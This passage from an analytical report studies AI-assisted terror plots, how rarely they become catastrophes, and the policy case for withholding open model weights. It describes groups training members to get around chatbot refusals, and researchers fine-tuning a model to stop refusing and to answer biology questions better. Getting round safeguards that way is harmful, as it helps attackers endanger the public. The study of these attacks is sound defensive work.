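In January 2025, a soldier killed himself in Las Vegas just before his Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Trump hotel. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the laws he would have to get around to buy materials, according to MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. The chatbot's contribution is hard to judge because a soldier may have known some of this already or been able to look it up elsewhere.

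In May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the main suspect and injuring four other people. The FBI said that records from an AI chat application showed the suspect had researched powerful explosions, but officials did not name the application (NBC Los Angeles, *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program*, 2025), so outsiders can't tell which company's safeguards failed, or whether the application had any.

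People have also used chatbots before attacks that required no technical knowledge. The man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025 had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there, according to transcripts in WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). His question may be evidence of intent, but the answer would hardly have made him more capable of carrying out an attack.

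The ICCT researchers Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova compiled the most careful collection of such cases in October 2026. They looked for plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI played a part in preparing violence, and excluded the much more common use of AI for propaganda. They counted "at least eleven" plots since the start of 2025 but analysed twelve, which would be consistent if, for example, one of the twelve dates from before 2025. Some of the evidence is thin. In their opening example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 over a suspected school attack. Police allege that he used AI "in the potential planning", but most of the details are still secret.

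The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism searched more widely and found more cases, 30 worldwide with a combined death toll of more than 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One of them, a car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, falls outside ICCT's region. The National reports at least a dozen deaths, while Small Wars Journal (2026) gives eleven. According to the charge sheet, a member of the cell had asked a commercial chatbot for engineering advice on the bomb. The bomb maker also used YouTube, so it is unclear how much difference the chatbot made.

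On either figure, the Delhi bombing passes a threshold of ten deaths. Anyone who says there has been no AI-assisted mass-casualty attack therefore has to limit the claim to chemical or biological attacks, set a higher threshold, or argue that the chatbot's help made no difference.

### What the Boko Haram interviews add

Police files mostly describe individuals and small cells, but Antonia Juelich's Cambridge study shows how a large armed group uses AI. She conducted nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. Several told her that the group held training sessions, reportedly led by people linked to Islamic State, on how to open accounts, phrase questions and get around refusals.

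Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the group has used AI since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and hide its activities. She adds that such cases have not reached the catastrophic threshold that concerns AI safety experts, by which she presumably means far more than ten deaths.

A former commander told her that "trial and error can kill you" and that "AI gives you accuracy." But when the group trained for AI-assisted motorcycle jumps copied from a film, 18 fighters died and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder. Good instructions did not replace practice even for a stunt the fighters could watch on a screen, and laboratory work probably involves at least as much tacit knowledge.

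The interviews are limited evidence because all 27 people had left the group and were describing events from memory, and nobody has matched their accounts with a provider's logs. But the interviews reveal routine use of AI that would never appear in a count of arrests. They also weaken the argument that terrorists are slow to adopt AI, at least for conventional weapons.

### Why the number of plots is hard to interpret

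Chatbots are now so common that many violent people will have used one, just as they will have used a search engine. In 2025 there were 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union, about half of which failed or were foiled, according to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). If the plotters in 40 percent of those attacks had asked a chatbot something relevant, there would be 18 cases in the EU in one year, yet ICCT found about a dozen across Europe and North America in nearly two years. Either the real share is lower than 40 percent, or police and courts often don't mention chatbot use.

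For the same reason, the growth from Hall's single case to Tech Against Terrorism's 30 does not measure how fast the danger grew. More plotters are probably using chatbots, but investigators have also started to look for chatbot use and journalists have started to ask about it. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman of OpenAI told the public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders in England that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation, but it is a reasonable one.

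To show that AI made an attack more likely or deadlier, a researcher would have to compare plotters who used it with similar plotters who did not. Nobody has published a good comparison of this kind. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but finds limited evidence that it significantly increases operational capability.

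### Plots and crimes with poisons

Since the start of 2025, police or courts have dealt with several very different cases that would match a search for "chatbot" and "poison" or similar terms.

| Case | Intended target | Reported use of AI | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin plot, India, 2025 | Crowds | Research on materials and suppliers | Charges filed |
| Chemical weapon plot, Quebec, 2026 | The public | None reported | Charges filed |
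| Alleged poisoning, North Carolina, 2025 | One person | Questions about poisons | Charges dropped |
| Alleged poisoning, Wisconsin | One person | Questions about harmful amounts | Criminal complaint |
| Hoax letters, Ohio, 2025 | Public officials | Discussion of threats and likely sentences | Guilty plea |

Only the Indian case combines reported use of AI with a plan to poison many people. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) says the private firm Indago Technologies reported that the accused doctor used search engines and at least one chatbot to research chemicals and suppliers. The other public source for the claim is the investigator who spoke to the New York Times.

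Saiyed had not yet isolated any ricin. Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed* reports that officers said he was two stages away from producing it. They had stopped his car near a toll plaza and found three pistols, ammunition and about four litres of castor oil, and later found more material and equipment at his home. No public account credits an AI company with discovering the plot. The guns may have exposed it, and if so, a plotter interested only in poison might have gone undetected for longer.

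The alleged Quebec plot was similar. CityNews' *Quebec City man intended to build chemical weapon in attack* (2026) reports that Canadian authorities accuse a 24-year-old man of communicating with Islamic State online and gathering information to build a chemical weapon. Neither this report nor the official statement on the Indian charges mentions AI, but that does not rule out its use in either case.

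The two poisoning cases involved one intended victim each. In North Carolina, a police affidavit said a woman had asked ChatGPT about ricin and other poisons before allegedly spiking her husband's drink, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 for lack of evidence, and her husband later filed the lawsuit against OpenAI. He says he found a note in her handwriting that included a reminder to "clear all convos", Hindustan Times reports. If the note is genuine, it shows that a user could easily try to delete evidence linking a crime to a chatbot.

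The Wisconsin suspect was a virus researcher who worked with toxic chemicals. He allegedly contaminated a colleague's water bottle after asking ChatGPT what amounts were harmful, according to a report that Instapundit reposted as *COVID scientist accused of using ChatGPT in alleged poisoning plot against rival*. He already had training and access, so AI may have saved him only a few minutes. But the case shows that someone with professional skills may ask a commercial chatbot a question that later incriminates them.

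In Ohio, a man sent nearly 50 letters containing white powder, which he sometimes called ricin, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Albany man pleads guilty*. Hoodline's *White powder fear mailer New Albany man cops to 31 counts* (2026) reports that he discussed the threats with a chatbot and asked it what sentence he might face. Someone compiling a database carelessly could record this as an AI-assisted ricin attack, although the chatbot reportedly gave no help with a poison.

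### Twelve plots and an unknown probability

If each of ICCT's twelve plots had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a chemical or biological catastrophe, the formula would give

12 × 0.001 = 0.012 expected catastrophes.

If twelve plots occurred in the 22 months from January 2025 to October 2026, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, plots at that rate would lead to one catastrophe about every 150 years on average. If the chance were 1 in 100, they would lead to one about every 15 years. A government might reasonably respond very differently to those two estimates, and the record of plots can't show which is closer to the truth. The probability of seeing no catastrophe among twelve plots is 98.8 percent with the lower chance and 88.6 percent with the higher one. At the usual 95 percent level, twelve plots without a catastrophe rule out only a chance above about 22 percent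 per plot.

The NRC estimates its conditional probabilities from the failure rates of separate parts rather than from observed meltdowns. An analyst could try the same with a plot by multiplying the chances that the plotter turns to biology, obtains what is needed, makes something that works, avoids arrest and manages to harm many people. But nobody has good data on any of these. If the analyst knew each of the five chances only to within a factor of three, the product could be wrong by up to a factor of 243 in either direction.

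Past plots involving unconventional weapons give a loose upper limit on how often such plots cause mass casualties. At most five of Binder's 593 events, or about 1 in 119, are known to have killed more than a hundred people with the agent. For ricin, Alexe cites an Indian assessment that counts more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none with mass casualties. By the usual calculation, the chance of mass casualties could still be as high as 7 percent per ricin plot. Most of these plots took place before chatbots existed, and many got no further than crude material, which is one of the problems that better advice might solve.

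The chance for an ordinary bomb plot must be much lower. If it is 1 in 100,000 and the chance for the Indian ricin plot was 1 in 100, twelve bomb plots would add 0.00012 to the sum and the ricin plot would add 0.01, or 99 percent of the total. Both probabilities are invented, but the sum would be similarly lopsided under most plausible values, as it is for nuclear precursors. Counting conventional plots more accurately would therefore hardly change the total.

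The number of precursors also depends on where the analyst draws the line.

| What counts as a precursor | Number | Sum at 1 in 1,000 | Sum at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots that ICCT analysed | 12 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Tech Against Terrorism's cases | 30 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's referrals to police in one quarter | More than 200 | 0.2 | 2 |

The number in the bottom row comes from OpenAI's evidence to the Southport Inquiry, as reported by HeadTopics. The resulting estimate of two expected catastrophes in three months is absurd because it applies the same probability of catastrophe to milder and milder events. In October 2026, police in Sydney charged a man who had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot children at a nearby childcare centre. His lawyer called it a stress-induced outburst that began when he asked the chatbot about an ear infection, according to The Straits Times' *Man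 arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*. If the lawyer is right, there was no plot, and the probability that the event would lead to a catastrophe was close to zero.

Leaving out undiscovered plots makes an estimate of the risk of larger attacks too low. Plotters try to hide their failures, which plant operators have to report, and the plotters who stay hidden are probably more careful than those the police catch. Suppose twelve known plots each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing mass casualties, and four unknown plots each had a 1 in 100 chance. The known plots would add 0.012 to the expected number of mass-casualty attacks and the unknown ones 0.04, so more than three quarters of the risk would come from plots that are not in the data.

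### Is a bomb plot a step towards a biological attack?

Adding conventional and biological plots together makes sense only if a conventional plot is a step towards a biological one, and in most cases it probably isn't. Someone who builds a bomb needs different materials and skills from someone who grows a pathogen, and usually gets a result much sooner.

Motives differ too. About a third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18. European officials also worry about young people who commit violence to gain status in online communities, often without a clear ideology. A teenager who wants to film an attack for his friends has little reason to spend two years on laboratory work that may fail. A cult or a well-funded group has more patience, but no such group appears in the best-known cases from Europe and North America.

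In the switches Binder recorded, plotters abandoned unconventional plots for conventional ones, rather than the reverse. If AI made the unconventional plan look easier, fewer people might give it up, and biological plots would then increase without bombings increasing first.

One decent argument for taking conventional plots seriously as warnings about biological ones is that some people want to kill as many others as possible and choose a weapon by what they think they can make. Boko Haram's reported interest in mass-casualty weapons fits this description, and the accused doctor in India had collected guns as well as the material for ricin. Better advice could change which weapon such people choose.

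The other argument is that conventional and biological plotters who use a chatbot must take some of the same steps. They have to think of asking it, get past its refusals and trust its answers. Conventional cases show that plotters do all three. Suppose an analyst had assumed that 10 percent of future biological plotters would consult a chatbot, and now expects 50 percent to. The expected number of AI-assisted biological plots should then rise fivefold. But the expected total number of biological plots, and the number that succeed, should rise only if the chatbot's advice persuades more people to try or solves a problem that would have stopped them.

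Small conventional attacks are much better evidence about large conventional ones. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense that differences in knowledge, planning and logistics largely explain why Islamic State's attack in Paris killed 130 people while the San Bernardino attack killed 14. AI can help with all three. The Paris attackers also had a larger team and the support of an organisation, so better planning can't account for the whole difference. But a bomber who fails because of poor instructions has completed most of the steps towards a mass-casualty bombing. An analyst could estimate the remaining steps from thousands of past attacks, which is much closer to what the NRC does.

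### How people misread near misses

A near miss is a precursor that stopped short of catastrophe through luck or a late barrier. "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, noted that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them. The paper suggested that organisations with very few cases to study examine each one in more detail and consider what could easily have happened instead, though a rich story about a single event may persuade everyone without being right.

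A foiled plot can raise the expected rate of attacks even though it is also evidence that police can stop them. Suppose an analyst expects one serious plot in ten years and thinks police are as likely to miss it as to stop it, with little confidence in either figure. The expected rate of attacks is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year. In the next year, police stop one plot. With a gamma prior for the rate of plots and a flat prior for the chance that police miss one, the expected rate of plots rises to 0.18 a year and the chance of missing one falls to a third. The expected rate of attacks therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.061 a year. A year with no plot would have lowered it to 0.045.

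A foiled plot should usually worry the analyst a little more than a quiet year, even though both end without an attack. It could be less worrying than a quiet year if the analyst already knew how common plots were and was mainly uncertain how well the police could stop them.

Many people treat near misses as successes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in "How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk" (2008). Participants in one task controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who knew that earlier drives in similar weather had ended without damage were more willing to drive on. They had the same information about the probability of failure as everyone else, but the earlier drives made the danger feel smaller to them.

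Surviving a danger can still be evidence of safety, despite Dillon and Tinsley's result. If the rover's failure rate had been unknown, several safe drives would have been a good reason to lower the estimate. For terrorism the rate is unknown, so some reassurance may be justified, but only as much as the numbers support. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people take fewer precautions after a near miss if they notice mainly that nothing bad happened, and more if they notice how close the disaster came. "Police stop ricin plot" and "doctor was two stages from making ricin" describe the same event, but they could easily lead officials to different decisions about precautions.

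Another common mistake is to assume that small and large accidents come in a fixed proportion. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that among accidents of the same kind, for every one with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers often drew this as a pyramid and concluded that cutting minor accidents would cut deaths in the same proportion. Critics such as Fred Manuele have pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, that the ratio varies widely with the kind of work, and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones.

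In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied too much on its personal injury rate to judge safety. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. A count of AI-assisted stabbings and bombings could mislead governments in the same way. It could fall because chatbots got better at refusing questions about explosives, even as the risk of a biological attack grew, or it could rise while that risk stayed the same.

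### What an incident record would need to hold

Existing databases record too little to support a precursor analysis. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, covers several groups and individuals at once, so a tally of such entries would count news stories rather than plots. The entry's machine-written explanation describes AI's role as "pivotal", but the sources for many of the underlying cases show only that someone asked a chatbot a question.

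A more useful record would contain at least the following:

| What to record | Why it is needed | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| All plots in which police searched the devices, including those without AI | To compare plotters who used AI with those who did not | Quebec, where reports do not mention AI |
| What the user asked, what the model answered and whether the user acted on it | To separate help from mere conversation | The Ohio hoax letters |
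| Other sources of information | To estimate uplift | The Delhi bomb maker's use of YouTube |
| The furthest stage reached and what stopped the plot | To estimate the conditional probability | The Indian ricin plot |
| Who made each claim and what a court decided | To correct the entry later | The dropped charges in North Carolina |
| The model and the safeguards in force | To avoid applying old results to new models | Palm Springs, where officials did not name the application |
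| Dates of the first question, first warning, arrest and publication | To measure the detection lag | Tumbler Ridge |

The compilers should also include plans that people gave up. Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts would have been among the most informative events in such a record, because they showed that a group was repeatedly trying to make unconventional weapons. Two people should classify each case independently, since "AI assisted the plot" can mean many different things. Much of the detail would have to stay confidential to protect trials and avoid teaching others how to carry out attacks, but the compilers could publish totals and let outside auditors check the files.

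Anyone collecting reports of AI misuse would have to accept many useless ones. The NRC dropped 85 percent of the reports it received in 2024, which it can do because operators file them under a common set of rules. AI companies and police forces have no common rules for reporting such misuse. If they send in only the cases they think are serious, nobody else can check what they left out.

A complete record of plots could show whether plotters were getting further than they used to. In the Indian case, a trained doctor with money and outside guidance reportedly stopped short of making ricin. If several people with no scientific training got past that point within a year or two, the authorities would have a strong reason to raise their estimate of the risk, even if police had stopped every one of them. But even a complete record would not be enough to estimate the chance that a plot ends in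 a biological catastrophe, because that would require good estimates for steps that hardly anyone has completed.

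## Why evidence comes too late for released model weights

Evidence of misuse is useful only to someone who can act on it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can ban a user, tighten a filter or switch the model off, but it gives up all of these options for that model once it publishes the weights, or parameters.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw the model. When people run the model on their own machines, the developer has no logs of what they do and no accounts to ban. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. It can take down its download page, but it can't delete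 the copies that other people have made. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could keep logs and close accounts, but an attacker doesn't have to use one.

Evidence of misuse can improve the developer's next release without correcting the weights already released. Such evidence is also harder to get, because investigators may need the attacker's computer to identify the model.

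### What the option to withdraw is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Development is irreversible, but a preserved area can still be developed later. If people may later learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it now has extra value because they can act on what they learn. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Neither result requires the decision maker to dislike risk.

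The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose that it brings a benefit of 10 a period for two periods, and that there is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous and also causes harm of 150 a period. Its expected value per period is

10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2.5,

so an irrevocable release is worth 5. Now suppose that the developer can withdraw the model after the first period, and let d be the chance that monitoring has revealed the danger by then. Withdrawing a dangerous model avoids harm of 150 and gives up a benefit of 10, so it saves 140. The revocable release is worth

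5 + 0.05 × d × 140 = 5 + 7d.

The option to withdraw more than doubles the value of the release, from 5 to 12, if monitoring is certain to reveal the danger, but adds nothing if monitoring can't detect it.

For fraud, d is close to 1, but for a biological attack it is probably much lower. Suppose that each period lasts a year and that the dangerous model leads to one plot, which starts at a random time in the first year. Suppose also that plots take two years on average to come to light, following the exponential distribution used earlier for detection lags. The chance of discovering the plot by the end of the first year is then about 21 percent, so the revocable release is worth 6.5. If half of all plots never come to light, it is worth 5.7. Provider logs could raise d, but only if staff recognise which requests are connected to a plot.

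Hosting also makes a model less useful to people who can't send their data to an outside company or who need to modify the model. The table shows what happens if this reduces the benefit from 10 to 9 or 8 per period.

| Chance that monitoring reveals the danger | Published weights | Hosted, benefit 10 | Hosted, benefit 9 | Hosted, benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
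| 21% | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 5 | 12 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

When d is 21 percent, publishing the weights is better than hosting if hosting loses even a tenth of the benefit. This weakens any defense of closed models that rests mainly on companies' ability to withdraw them. But the table uses the same harm for hosted and published models. If the company's filters prevented half of the harm, a hosted model with a benefit of 9 would be worth 10.5 even if monitoring revealed nothing. For biological attacks, the chance that filters might prevent harm is therefore a better argument for hosting than the option to withdraw the model.

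### How far open models trail closed ones

Withdrawing a model achieves little if people can download another one that is just as capable. The value of withdrawal therefore depends on how far open-weight models are behind the withdrawn model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months. It would be six months if Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, rather than accepting a difference that could be chance. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed developers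 don't always release their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, adds that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that companies train their models to work with.

AISI's figure, also from 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, but Epoch used a different measure, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened.

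In the two-period example, if an equally capable open model appears four to seven months after a hosted one, withdrawing the hosted model after a year comes too late, because people who want the dangerous ability can use the open model. One company's irrevocable release can therefore remove most of the value of another company's option to withdraw its model.

Neither figure measures biological capability. AISI warns against drawing inferences from its results to other capabilities, and Epoch's index is an average that could hide an unusual strength or weakness in laboratory work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI scored compliance and detail rather than accuracy, so a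 detailed wrong answer would count as much as a correct one. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 open and closed models, but it also measures what they refuse. Users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so refusals are a poor guide to how dangerous those models are.

### Testing an attacker's version before release

Finding the danger before release is worth more than finding it a period later, because the developer can then prevent the harm in both periods. If a test has a chance t of revealing the danger, and the developer withholds the model when it does, an otherwise irrevocable release is worth 5 + 14t. For a model whose weights will be published, testing before release is also the last chance to prevent the release from doing harm.

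Developers of open models have often tested how frequently a model refuses unsafe requests, which shows little about what an attacker could do after modifying it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build the attacker's version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company was about to release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

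The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general ability. It then trained the model to answer biology questions better using a web browser. It compared the result with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with a non-refusing version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss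 in August 2025.

SecureBio, a non-profit, helped to run four more biology tests, on which the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, which gives a rough measure of the gap between open and closed models in biology. But this compares only two models, and the altered one had undergone expensive extra training. OpenAI had also gone beyond o3 a few weeks before gpt-oss, when it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology.

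The team didn't retrain the rival open models the way it retrained gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The study's "worst case" is also only a lower limit on the real one, because the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker with better data might get more from the model.

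The comparison is also out of date. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. A finding that one open model stayed below o3 is therefore weak evidence about the open models now available. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 didn't fill this gap because it didn't test a version with its built-in safeguards removed.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

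A developer could instead try to make a model with no dangerous knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some models were trained on data from which documents on dual-use biology had been removed, and the others on unfiltered data for comparison. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. Two-stage filtering, in which a small model reviewed documents containing suspicious terms, used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

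The researchers measured the models' dangerous knowledge with proxy questions that are not very dangerous themselves. A model could get 46 percent of the original multiple-choice questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers used stricter versions. On these, the filtered models showed much less knowledge of dual-use biology than the unfiltered one, and they had no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

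The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid the best of those later safeguards.

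This is a promising result, but 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They think good training data would be a more serious obstacle, since the relatively harmless dataset they used and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, though nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

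The filtered models also did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. A model that knows no virology can still summarise a virology paper, and many current models can search the web. None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that the user could read the supplied text without the model, so the uplift may be small. That is a fair point about short factual answers, but it is less convincing if the model can combine many papers or explain why an experiment failed.

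OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet in OpenAI's study, the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the halving. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a large collection may be enough to learn most of what it contains. But it suggests that a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject has to remove nearly all of the relevant text. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains, and an experiment with small models can't rule that out.

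### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and older technologies already create. If that added risk is small, withholding the weights prevents little harm. The paper found that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk for threats such as biological weapons. It also explained that earlier studies disagreed partly because they looked at different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

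The paper proposes a risk assessment in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An analyst should:

1. specify the threat;
2. estimate the existing risk without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. present evidence of the added risk;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

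Many alarming demonstrations fail at the second step because they show that a model answered a dangerous question but do not show whether a web search would have found the same answer.

Openness also has large benefits. Kapoor and colleagues mention innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and a researcher can rely on it staying the same from year to year. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how the filtering had changed them.

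Open models can help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. His objection is probably even stronger for biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer than a software fix.

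The marginal-risk argument rightly compares a new model with what is already available, but this comparison can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose ten open models are released in turn, and each raises the annual risk of an attack by 10 percent over what was already available. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, yet together the ten would multiply the risk by about 2.6. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about gpt-oss, and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. One remedy would be to compare each new model with both its latest rivals and what people could do at a fixed date, such as the end of 2024.

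Marginal risk can also change after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the comparison with existing tools but says it doesn't show how much harm a model could later cause. Users may train the model further, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A developer has to estimate what other people will do with the weights over several years, using better tools than exist at release.

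### Monitor, then act

In July 2024, in response to an executive order from President Biden, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict those then available. The agency had considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while keeping the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It thought the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Its proposals for collecting better evidence included encouraging standards and, if appropriate, requiring audits and disclosures, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

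This was reasonable advice in 2024, when open models were much weaker. Policy then moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models that July. Some of the monitoring has continued. CAISI dated its report on GLM-5.2 just over three weeks after the model's release. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models, which a company could still withdraw after release. The Next Web reports that the framework so far does not cover open models, which nobody can withdraw.

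"Monitor, then act" can't work for model weights if the government waits for evidence about a model that is already public. It could work if closed models showed what to expect from the open ones that follow. The government would monitor how people used the strongest closed models and, if it saw serious misuse, restrict open models before they became as capable.

The time available is only four to seven months, though, and that long without an attack is very little evidence. With an average detection lag of two years, and the same assumptions as before, four months without a detected attack provide about as much evidence as ten days of monitoring with no lag, and seven months about as much as four weeks. A closed model's record also partly reflects its filters, which users could remove from an open successor. Attacks would almost certainly come to light too late, so the warning would have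 to come from logs or capability tests.

Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were arguably a warning that open-weight models might soon have dangerous capabilities. Two months later, in the same week that the White House published its plan encouraging open weights, an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Epoch's index, 145.8 to 143.4. The difference is within the margin of error and the index does not specifically measure biological capability, so the Qwen model may not have been dangerous. But a government that meant to act on warnings from closed models would have had about two months to find out whether a comparable open model was dangerous.

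To prevent a release, a government would also need authority over the developer. The US government can restrict what American companies publish, subject to the courts, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. A rule that bound only American developers would reduce the benefits of openness and might prevent little of the harm.

Developers can themselves keep the choice open for a while by delaying a release. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to test and strengthen the safeguards in that time, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it worked with vetted security partners. If a period in the earlier example lasts a year, a two-week delay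 loses about 0.1 in that example's units, so a test during the delay would be worthwhile if it had even a 1 percent chance of revealing the danger. That holds only if the company would cancel the release in response. If it would publish the weights whatever the test found, the delay's only value is the time it gives defenders to prepare.

In October, after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Epoch reported that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. This was a controlled test, and Z.ai had already warned that the model was good at such work. By then nobody could recall the weights, but browser makers could still shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

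Wallace and colleagues likewise call for more investment in society's resilience to biological threats as open models improve. That could include disease surveillance, faster vaccine production and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. These defences would help whichever model an attacker used. But they can take years to build, so a government that waited for evidence of misuse before starting would probably face the first attack without them.

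## What experiments and expert forecasts add

Researchers can learn something about the dangerous uses of AI without waiting for an attack. For example, they can test whether a chatbot helps volunteers with harmless laboratory tasks. To estimate the probability of an attack from the results, researchers have so far mostly asked experts.

### What a trial can count

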